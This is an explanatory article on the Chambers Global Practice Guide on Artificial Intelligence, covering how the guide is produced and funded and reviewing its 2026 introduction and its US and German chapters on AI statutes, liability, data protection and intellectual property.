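# The Chambers Global Practice Guide on Artificial Intelligence

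## How the guide is written, published and used

The Chambers Global Practice Guide on Artificial Intelligence is a yearly reference work on artificial intelligence (AI) law. Chambers and Partners, a London company best known for ranking lawyers, publishes it. Law firms write it, each answering the same list of questions about the law of its own jurisdiction. A jurisdiction is usually a country but can be part of one with its own statutes, such as an American state. The current edition, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), is dated 21 May 2026 and covers more than 30 jurisdictions.

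### The publisher and its rankings

Chambers dates from 1990 and ranks lawyers and law firms in about 200 jurisdictions. It belongs to Abry Partners, an American private equity firm. Its previous owner, the British private equity firm Inflexion, had held it since 2018, according to Global Legal Post's *Abry Partners to buy legal rankings platform Chambers in deal worth £400m*. Inflexion (2023) announced the sale to Abry in November 2023, at a price that valued Chambers at more than £400 million. Inflexion then reinvested and took a minority stake, according to its *Chambers and Partners*. No report of a later sale had appeared by December 2026.

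Chambers' own researchers compile the rankings, and law firms may send them submissions. AI is a recent addition, and Chambers describes the research behind the worldwide list of AI practices in its *Ranking tables* as preliminary. The first British table of AI lawyers came out in November 2025 and listed seven people, as most of the field is too new to have its own specialists. Gill (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the approach as tentative.

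Outside lawyers write Chambers's practice guides, and Chambers edits them. Its rankings are meant to help clients choose a lawyer, while a guide chapter explains the law and comes from a firm that hopes to attract clients. Chambers (2025) traces the guides to 2013, when it published two, on life sciences and on corporate mergers and acquisitions. It now counts more than 106 recurring titles.

### The making of a chapter

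Each guide has a contributing editor, a lawyer whom Chambers picks from its own rankings. According to Chambers, this editor writes the introduction and decides which issues every chapter must cover. Nils Lölfing of Bird & Bird, an international law firm, edited the 2024 and 2025 AI guides, and the firm also wrote the 2026 introduction. Bird & Bird contributed the chapters on Denmark, Germany and the United Arab Emirates in 2024 and 2025, so colleagues of the contributing editor were writing about issues the editor had chosen.

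Chambers then signs up a firm for each jurisdiction. The main form is the Law and Practice chapter, a set of answers of 6,000 to 8,000 words, according to Chambers' *Contribute to a Practice Guide*, its page for prospective authors. The other is the Trends and Developments article of 1,500 to 3,500 words, in which a firm writes freely about something current in its jurisdiction. The United States has both in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Debevoise & Plimpton, a New York firm, wrote the Law and Practice chapter, and seven lawyers at another American firm wrote Trends and Developments articles for several US jurisdictions, according to Sidley's *Chambers 2026 Global Practice Guide for Artificial Intelligence*.

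The standard contract, Chambers' *Global Practice Guide Terms* (2023), puts most of the responsibility for accuracy on the firm, which warrants that its statements of fact are correct. Chambers may send proofs, and a firm that returns no corrections within 14 days, or another limit set in the schedule, is taken to have confirmed that the text is true and accurate. A firm that misses the deadline by less than three months may still get into the online version. After that, Chambers may give the jurisdiction to someone else.

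The contract also requires the firm to tell Chambers "without unreasonable delay" of any legal development after publication that might call for an amendment. It does not require Chambers to revise the text, although revisions do seem to happen. Chambers' catalogue, *Global Practice Guides*, shows an update of 12 December for the commercial contracts guide published in early November 2025. The AI guide still had its May date in mid-September 2026.

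Every firm answers the same numbered questions, so readers can compare the answers online. They select jurisdictions and topics, and the website shows the matching passages together. This feature has existed since at least 2022. It saves a good deal of reading, but it depends on the questions fitting each legal system, which they sometimes do not.

The UK law firm Burges Salmon wrote the British chapter of 2025. In Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Comparisons* (2025), three consecutive answers in the chapter's part on AI-specific law consist of one sentence: "This section is not relevant in this jurisdiction." That part covers statutes and regulations written for AI, and the UK had no such statute. Readers can't tell from such an answer whether the country has no rule on the point or the question suits some other legal system. The answer can also mislead readers who look no further,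 because Burges Salmon explains elsewhere in the chapter that British companies selling AI systems in the European Union come under the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

A year later the international firm CMS took over the British chapter. In Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026), two questions in the same part still get the reply that there is no applicable information, and two more get a cross-reference to an earlier answer. CMS discusses negligence, defective products, criminal law and employment at length in its first answer, on general legal background. A reader who selects a narrower topic may have to follow the references back to find that discussion.

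The change of author also makes it harder to compare editions. In 2025, Burges Salmon wrote that very few British judgments had dealt with AI directly. In 2026, CMS described a growing body of them, in six clusters. New cases explain some of the difference, but CMS also counted "quasi-judicial" decisions. Some of the apparent change in the law between the two editions therefore reflects what each firm chose to include.

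### Editions and coverage

The 2025 guide was at least the fourth edition, although Bird & Bird's *Chambers Artificial Intelligence 2025 guide* calls it the "2nd edition". Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2022* (2022) has an introduction by Moses & Singer, a New York firm. A Singapore chapter followed in May 2023, which the lawyers Lim Chong Kin and Cheryl Seah announced in Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2023). Bird & Bird's *Chambers Artificial Intelligence 2024 guide* records the next edition. Bird & Bird may have counted only the editions it introduced, though it does not say so. No edition older than 2022 has come to light, so the guide probably began that year.

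| Edition | Date | Introduction | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 May 2022 | Moses & Singer | No figure given |
| 2023 | May 2023 | Not known | Singapore among them |
| 2024 | 2024 | Nils Lölfing, Bird & Bird | Denmark, Germany, Portugal and the UAE among them |
| 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Nils Lölfing, Bird & Bird | Close to 30 |
| 2026 | 21 May 2026 | Bird & Bird | More than 30 |

Chambers gives the total number of jurisdictions for 2026 but does not name them in the introduction, and there appears to be no complete list elsewhere. The guide certainly covers the United States, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but it is harder to say which large countries it leaves out. Bird & Bird discusses Chinese law in the introduction, but that does not show that the guide has a chapter on China. The total may also slightly overstate the guide's reach if Chambers counts American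 states separately.

The subject matter has changed more than the number of jurisdictions. Moses & Singer devoted most of the 2022 introduction to data as a company asset. The firm explained algorithms and neural networks, advised on contracts with technology suppliers, and proposed its own licensing model, in which a database owner grants rights to use the database for particular decisions. By 2025, Chambers listed the subjects as industry uses of AI, AI-specific legislation, generative AI, liability, intellectual property, cybersecurity, and environmental and social concerns. The 2026 list adds subjects including agentic AI, supply chain accountability, antitrust, data protection and AI governance. The guide had already covered some of the additions in 2025, when Burges Salmon wrote about data protection and Bird & Bird mentioned the buying of AI technology as one of the year's subjects.

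The most substantial addition is agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Bird & Bird points out in the Chambers introduction that one such system can fall under data protection, financial, consumer, competition and cybersecurity law at once. The firm draws on a March 2026 paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, which sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. The regulators say existing duties still apply however independently a system acts. Bird & Bird concludes that, in practice, responsibility falls mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

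Two of the subjects now have their own guides. Chambers published *Healthcare AI* on 5 August 2026 and *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* on 2 September. The second does have a Chinese chapter, and it reports that the Beijing Internet Court has accepted selecting, arranging and repeatedly refining prompts as enough human input for copyright. A reader with a copyright question should probably start there, as it is more specialised and more than three months newer.

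### Readers, authors and money

Chambers aims the guides at companies' in-house lawyers and senior managers, and distributes them to these readers free of charge. Law firms, banks and accountancy firms also read them. Bird & Bird says the AI guide is also meant for compliance staff, and suggests that newcomers start with the answers on general law and AI-specific legislation. It thinks more experienced readers will get the most from those on agentic AI, liability, procurement and governance, where the law is least settled.

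The guide is free to readers, but each contributing firm's contract requires it to pay Chambers an annual "GPG Charge" for publishing its contribution. The amount appears on a separate form and is not public. The agreement renews automatically for 12 months at a time unless one side gives 90 days' notice, and Chambers may raise the charge by up to 5% on renewal. These terms took effect in April 2023. It is unclear from them whether Chambers ever waives the charge, for example for a contributing editor. Chambers keeps full editorial control, and the firm promises not to try to influence its choice of other contributors.

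The firm gets exposure to people who hire lawyers. Chambers tells prospective authors that winning work takes "recognised, independent validation" and offers the guides as a way to obtain it. But "independent" is an overstatement, because the firm writes about its own field and pays to have the text published. Contributors also receive badges, images for social media and a banner for their email signatures. Chambers' *Increase reach and demonstrate your firm's excellence* (2025) gives instructions for using them, but mixes advice on the contributor's badge with advice on the badge for ranked lawyers. Only the badge for ranked lawyers reflects a judgement by Chambers' researchers.

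Chambers is also inconsistent about who writes the guides. In its description of the series, it says that the individual contributors are ranked in its directories "as the best in their field". But on its page for prospective authors, it offers each firm four places per guide, "including unranked lawyers", as a way to build their reputations. A ranked partner may well lead most teams, but if the offer is genuine, the contributors cannot all be ranked.

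This incentive is more likely to affect what a firm emphasizes than whether it states the law correctly, since a mistake would make the firm look bad to potential clients. A firm that sells compliance advice has some interest in making compliance look difficult and little interest in saying that a rule hardly matters in practice.

### Competing guides

Global Legal Group, another London publisher, used this format before Chambers. Its Global Legal Insights guide to AI, machine learning and big data came out in 2019 and covered 31 jurisdictions from the start. The first lead editors came from the American firm Shearman & Sterling, which announced their role in *Firm Leads the Inaugural Edition of AI Machine Learning* (2019). The Legal 500, which also ranks lawyers, followed in August 2023. Giangiacomo Olivi and Chiara Bocchi of the law firm Dentons supplied the questions for its *Artificial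 Intelligence* (2023). Shoosmiths, which wrote the British chapter of the Legal 500 guide in 2025, describes much the same readership as Chambers does. The Legal 500's questions also overlap with those in the Chambers guide, though some are more direct. Contributors to the 2026 British chapter, for example, had to say whether law or good practice requires human oversight of AI systems.

Some firms write for more than one publisher. CMS contributed a chapter to the Global Legal Insights guide four years before it took on the British chapter for Chambers. CMS Law-Now's *AI Machine Learning Big Data Laws and Regulations 2022* (2022) summarises that earlier chapter, which touched on a proposed new intellectual property right in data. The Chambers contract bars a firm from giving the same text to a direct competitor without consent, but the firm may write a new one. Agreement between two guides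 is therefore weaker confirmation of a point if the same lawyers wrote for both.

### Lasting divergence: the 2026 introduction

In the 2026 introduction, Bird & Bird mainly argues that national AI laws will continue to differ. The firm calls this divergence "the structural condition that practitioners must plan for" and rejects the idea that it is temporary.

The argument relies mainly on the contrast between the United States and the European Union. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 revoked the Biden administration's framework for AI and turned federal policy towards faster innovation and American dominance. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary. The states have passed their own differing laws instead (Bird & Bird wrongly states that Colorado's AI Act takes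 effect in early 2026). The EU AI Act combines product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. It provides for assessment before a system goes on the market and monitoring afterwards, and it applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell into the EU. The same AI system may therefore fall into different legal categories in the two jurisdictions, and a company that complies with one set of rules cannot assume that it complies with the other.

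In this account, the United Kingdom leaves AI to the regulators of each sector, who apply general principles and issue increasingly detailed guidance. China has what Bird & Bird considers the most extensive national system of AI rules outside the EU, built up from separate measures for particular uses and tied to an industrial strategy. The Chambers guide to AI and intellectual property lists such measures, including rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022), deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes (January 2023), and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). It also lists rules on human-like interactive AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, eight weeks after the main guide came out. China may also add a general AI statute. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends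 in China’s AI Governance*, but no official draft has appeared.

Bird & Bird shows that the rules differ today, but its forecast that they will stay different is less certain, and some of its own material suggests they may converge. South Korea has adopted a risk-based law modelled on Europe's. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would simplify parts of the AI Act and change its timetable, partly to improve competitiveness, which would bring Europe slightly closer to American priorities. The introduction also cites a February 2026 paper in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development sets out four paths for AI up to 2030, from a plateau to human-level or superhuman performance. Bird & Bird sensibly concludes from it that policy cannot rely on a single forecast, and the same caution applies to forecasts about regulation.

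In Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), Lölfing had also described a widening gap between America and Europe, but he saw the European side as undecided. He thought the American turn to deregulation was pushing the EU to reconsider its strictness, and that the EU might end up combining binding rules with voluntary commitments by companies. He doubted that voluntary measures would achieve much alone. His introduction ended by calling on governments, industry and innovators to work together on a stable framework. The 2026 text drops this appeal and advises companies to prepare for several sets of rules at once. It also gives far more space to what a company should do internally, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems and planning for incidents.

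The individual chapters show whether the differences are as deep as Bird & Bird believes. Those on the United States, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom can be compared on four questions: whether the jurisdiction has an AI-specific law and who enforces it, who is liable when an AI system causes harm, what rules govern personal data, and how intellectual property law treats the material used to train AI systems and their output. Bird & Bird regards liability as the most contested area of all. Data protection regulators have been among the most active in dealing with AI so far.

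## The United States chapter: general law and differing state statutes

Debevoise & Plimpton's Law and Practice chapter covers the United States but gives New York's rules the most space. Its main point is that American AI law still consists mostly of older law, including contract, negligence, product liability, privacy, intellectual property, discrimination, consumer protection, securities and employment law. Which of these matter depends on how a company uses a system, so a hiring tool and a customer chatbot raise different legal questions.

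### AI-specific law

The United States has no general federal AI act and no single regulator with authority over AI as a whole, so agencies rely on powers Congress gave them for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the broadest reach and has pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, a practice known as "AI washing". The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought similar cases against investment advisers. The Federal Communications Commission uses a telephone consumer law against AI-generated voices in robocalls.

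Debevoise thinks that official guidance often matters as much as legislation. Its main example is a circular letter from New York's Department of Financial Services about insurers that use AI or outside consumer data to set prices. The firm says sophisticated companies increasingly treat such guidance as mandatory even when it is not binding. This is plausible for insurers that the department regulates, but Debevoise gives no figures.

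New York has no single AI statute either, but it has several narrower ones. The RAISE Act applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and takes full effect on 1 January 2027. Other state laws cover AI companions, digital replicas of real people and, since 9 June 2026, synthetic performers in advertisements. New York City also regulates automated hiring tools under Local Law 144 and requires certain businesses to give notice when they collect biometric data.

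Debevoise's chapter covers state law unevenly. It mentions the RAISE Act repeatedly without explaining what a developer must do under it. Outside New York, it describes Colorado's law in a few sentences and Utah's in one, and it leaves out the major AI statutes that took effect in California and Texas on 1 January 2026. It also omits President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Readers need the shorter articles on individual states to fill these gaps.

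### Liability

No general liability statute specifically covers AI. People who suffer harm must rely on ordinary claims such as breach of contract, negligence, product liability, defamation or discrimination. Debevoise expects the hardest disputes to be about foreseeability and control. If a company offers a chatbot that it knows produces false information, a customer who relies on a false answer can argue that the company should have foreseen the harm.

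An AI system has no legal personhood, so responsibility stays with people and companies, including developers, deployers and employers. Dividing it among them is difficult. Debevoise says that contracts often do this through terms on testing, audit rights, human review and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses).

For agentic AI, Debevoise recommends controls like those a company would place on a person with privileged access, including narrow permissions, transaction limits, human approval for risky actions and a way to shut the system down. The advice is sensible, but the firm cites no case in which a court has decided who pays for an agent's mistake.

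### Personal data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. The rules come from sector-specific laws, state privacy laws, consumer protection law and contracts. Debevoise warns companies not to assume that they can train AI on data they collected for another purpose. It also notes that a growing number of states let people see, correct or delete their data, and that some regulate automated decisions, but it does not name the states.

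California's privacy regulations are one example, which the law firm Sidley describes in Chambers' *The Battle for AI Governance* (2026). A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Training such technology on personal data also requires an assessment. From 2027, people gain the right to be notified in advance, to opt out and to obtain information about the technology. These rights apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not apply when a company uses genuine human review.

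### Intellectual property

American law requires a human author for copyright and a human inventor who conceived the invention for a patent. Purely AI-generated output therefore has no copyright protection, although a person's selection, arrangement or editing of it may qualify. Debevoise advises companies to keep records of what their employees contributed.

The law on using copyrighted works to train AI is much less settled. Developers usually rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

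Debevoise singles out *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, a February 2025 decision of the federal court in Delaware. Ross had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. It trained the tool on memos that a contractor had prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and it rejected the fair use defence. Two of the fair use factors favoured Ross, partly because its tool did not show the headnotes to users. But its use was commercial and aimed at creating a competing product, and the court gave most weight to the likely harm to Thomson Reuters's market.

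The tool retrieved existing judgments and did not generate text, so the decision is a limited guide to cases about chatbots, as Debevoise recognises. The chapter does not explain the facts or mention that Ross appealed. It does say that training on lawfully acquired material may be easier to defend than training on pirated copies. A California federal judge made much the same distinction in *Bartz v Anthropic* in June 2025, but the chapter does not name that case.

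### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company hiring in New York City and Colorado buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiters interview only applicants with high scores. Federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age or disability apply in both places, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also apply, depending on the tool. Debevoise stresses that the employer remains responsible even though a vendor supplied the software.

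In New York City, Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary hiring or promotion decisions. A tool whose scores determine who gets an interview probably qualifies. Debevoise does not list the "concrete process requirements" it says the law imposes. The employer must have had an independent bias audit of the tool within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

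Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Debevoise describes it only as a "notice-and-rights framework"; the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the details. The law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, for example by ranking people. A company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to say how to request more information.

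The applicant may then ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the score. The company must keep records for three years. The vendor must give the company information about the software's intended uses, limitations and training data.

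Rejected applicants cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a curable violation. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and the court then divides fault between the vendor and the employer.

The statute also voids most contract terms that would protect either company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Debevoise does not mention this important exception to its advice about indemnities. For hiring, the firm generally advises companies to avoid relying solely on AI, test for unequal results and keep records. These steps would help in both places, but a company that took no others would still lack the published audit required in New York and the notices required in Colorado.

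### The contradiction over Colorado

The Chambers introduction and the United States chapter, both dated 21 May, conflict on the Colorado AI Act. In the introduction, Bird & Bird gives the act a date of early 2026. In the chapter, Debevoise writes that a new law, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the act and will take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's records show that Debevoise is right. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) confirms the date of signature and the repeal of the earlier provisions, and the bill contains the January date. The introduction probably relies on an old timetable. Colorado's original 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state moved the date to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Colorado made that change in August 2025, so Bird & Bird's date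 had been wrong for almost nine months at publication.

The original law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April, as Squire Patton Boggs reported. The US Justice Department had joined the case three days earlier, according to Gill. The replacement bill was under deliberation on 1 May and passed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the bill, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive". The earlier law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses on notices and individual rights.

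Debevoise therefore got the change into its chapter within a week of the signature, which is fast for a book-length reference work, but the introduction still differs from the chapter. Sidley's two articles are also inconsistent. Its California article dates a White House policy document to March 2025, while its Washington, DC article gives the correct date of March 2026. The state articles are not equally current either. The Texas article describes the position in early April, while the Florida article includes a law signed on 7 May. On state law, readers should trust the American texts over the introduction, and check the date of any statement they rely on.

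### What the shorter articles add

Sidley's five Trends and Developments articles cover much of what the Debevoise chapter omits. The most important addition is California's SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models. Their duties depend on their revenue and can include publishing a safety framework, reporting on new models before release, assessing catastrophic risks and notifying the state of critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It omits the outside audits and means of shutting a model down that an earlier bill, vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024, would have required.

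Sidley also shows that courts may strike such laws down. In August 2025 a federal judge barred California, on free speech grounds, from enforcing an election deepfake law against the people who had challenged it. But in March 2026 a judge refused xAI's request to suspend a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, mainly because the company had not yet produced enough evidence. xAI appealed.

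Texas's AI statute prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. In Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), Sidley contrasts this with New York City's Local Law 144, which the firm says requires employers to prevent discriminatory outcomes. That overstates the city's law, which requires an audit but does not limit how unequal the results may be. The Texas attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure. According to Driscoll's *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (2026), nobody had been sued or penalized under the Texas statute by June 2026.

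Massachusetts has no comprehensive AI statute, and its attorney general applies consumer protection, discrimination and privacy law instead. In Chambers' *Bridging Innovation and Accountability* (2026), Sidley describes how a 1986 statute that bars employers from using lie detectors has become relevant to hiring software. A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the statute over a video interview in which software analysed facial expressions and voice to assess traits such as honesty. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in 2024, and the parties later settled. More recent decisions suggest that the statute applies only if the employer actually uses the software to assess honesty.

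Florida has passed laws on particular problems, including political deepfakes, sexual imagery and the electricity and water use of data centres. A broader proposal, an AI Bill of Rights, passed the state Senate 35 to 2 in March 2026, but the House did not take it up. The House speaker wanted the federal government to regulate AI, as Sidley reports in Chambers' *Florida and the Future of AI* (2026).

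Chambers' *The Role of Washington, DC in AI Governance in the United States* (2026) is mostly about the federal government. It shows that FTC enforcement has been less steady than a reader of Debevoise might think. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing service whose software could generate fake reviews, because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. The agency has continued to pursue false claims about AI products. Sidley also describes the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

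A sixth article, by the trial firm Bailey & Glasser, covers lawyers' use of AI. It compares two decisions from February 2026 on whether using a chatbot forfeits legal confidentiality. A New York judge held that a criminal defendant who had used Anthropic's Claude without his lawyer's direction had forfeited it. A Michigan court reached the opposite result for a person who had no lawyer. The article attributes the difference to how AI tools store and reuse what people type, although the two users' situations also differed.

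### Changes since May 2026

Illinois has since gone further than California. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028.

New York has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act. Those with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. New York amended its act to align with California's, but California still allows 15 days for most such reports.

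Draft rules of 11 August for Colorado's AI law set standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review (Byte Back, 2026). The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

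The larger uncertainty is federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Congress dropped similar language from a defence bill. Days later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered officials to attach conditions to some federal broadband funding for states. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

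In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a draft bill on 4 June that would ban state AI regulation for three years, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the New York, Illinois and Colorado laws will take effect at the start of 2027.

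## The German chapter: a European regulation applied through national law

Germany takes its AI rules from the European Union and applies them through its own authorities and courts, according to the guide's chapter on Germany by Bird & Bird, which also wrote the guide's introduction. The country has no AI statute of its own, and the only AI-specific bill the chapter reports is about enforcement.

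An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a common standard that each country must write into its own statutes, as Germany has done for defective products and copyright. Contract law, most of the law on compensation for harm, and the powers of works councils (elected staff representatives) remain matters of national law.

Two months after publication, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's main duties, so several dates in the chapter are now wrong.

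### How the EU AI Act works

The act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A company's duties depend on the system's purpose and the company's role. The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, has the most duties. A deployer has fewer, but takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or rebrands it.

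The act bans some uses, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find victims of serious crimes, prevent an imminent threat or locate suspects in serious cases. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A system is high-risk if the act lists its use, as it does for hiring, staff evaluation, credit scoring, health insurance pricing, border control and the courts. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for bias, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.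 For certain systems, an approved testing body, such as the German inspection companies TÜV and DEKRA, must carry out the assessment.

Some deployers must also assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights. For employment decisions, Article 27 of the act imposes this duty only on public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Bird & Bird wrongly extends it to other private companies that use AI for those decisions.

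Transparency duties apply to systems at any level of risk. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human unless this is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Their providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for complying with copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing and report incidents. Bird & Bird twice places these rules in "Title VIII", but they are in Chapter V of the act as passed, which has chapters instead of titles. The act has no separate category for agentic AI, and an agent usually counts as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model.

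The act covers companies outside the EU if they sell in the EU or if people in the EU use their systems' output. An American vendor that sells hiring software to a German employer has the same duties as a German vendor.

### The Digital Omnibus and the duties now in force

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the proposal would have started the high-risk duties 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available, with fixed final dates in case these were late.

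The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the proposal on 16 June, and the member states' governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It drops the proposal's link to standards and uses only the final dates. The stated reason is that both the standards and the national authorities were late.

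| AI Act duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans; staff training in AI (weaker since July 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
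| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of early December 2026, everything in the table except the high-risk duties applies. The new bans cover systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material.

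Bird & Bird warned in several answers, but not all, that the Omnibus might delay the high-risk duties. In its opening answer, the firm tells employers that the act requires "full compliance" from August 2026, which is now 16 months too early. A reader who opens only that answer in the online comparison would not see the warning. Even after December 2027, a provider can keep selling a model of system already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

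The largest change for German industry concerns machinery. In May, Bird & Bird wrote that industrial robots could not avoid having to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, but noted that talks were continuing. The European Union has since moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

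The transparency duties started on schedule. The Commission has issued guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm COBALT. Bird & Bird described the draft code as if providers "must" combine hidden watermarks with information about a file's origin. Providers can follow the code as one way to approach the duty, but the binding rule is in the act.

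### What is left to Germany

Germany's main task is to decide who enforces the AI Act. The government's bill, known as the KI-MIG, gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which already enforces the EU's rules for online platforms in Germany. The agency would supervise AI systems on the market, approve testing bodies and run a centre to help other authorities. The Chambers chapter describes these structures as "established" in one answer, but makes clear in others that the bill was still before parliament. When the chapter appeared, Germany was more than nine months past the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming authorities, which Bird & Bird does not mention.

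Bird & Bird reported in the 2025 Chambers guide that the data protection authorities had argued for this role in a position paper, citing their experience. Under the bill, they keep their powers over personal data and must coordinate with the agency.

The Omnibus also reduces what national authorities will supervise. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about ChatGPT's compliance with the act would therefore normally go to the AI Office. The Federal Network Agency will mainly supervise other companies' systems, such as hiring software, and the businesses that use them.

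### Liability

As in the United States, someone harmed by an AI system must find a company or individual to sue. In a contract dispute, German law presumes fault once the claimant has proved a breach, but proving the breach can be difficult if only the supplier knows how the system works. Without a contract, the claimant normally has to prove fault, causation and damage. Bird & Bird thinks this will be hardest with AI agents, which may make many decisions across several tools before any harm appears. The firm also thinks the law is largely unsettled on when a contract made by an agent binds the person using it.

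The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove fault, but withdrew it in February 2025. That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive as the main reform. It treats software and AI systems as products, so manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, to presume facts that a claimant cannot easily prove. Compensation can also cover psychological harm and damage to data, as Ganado Advocates explains in the Chambers chapter on Malta.

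Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the old rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Germany published a draft act in September 2025, and it was still a draft when the German chapter came out. One answer in that chapter says the directive "now applies" to AI products, but this was premature because claimants need the national act.

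Bird & Bird points out that the new rights to evidence will mainly help people who sue over a defective product, not those who claim that a deployer was careless. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which the firm expected to help claimants from August 2026, but the Omnibus has postponed that duty too. Deployers are also in a weak position, because developers' contracts usually limit liability for what their models produce. The firm advises deployers to negotiate terms on what an agent may do by itself and who pays if it does more than that.

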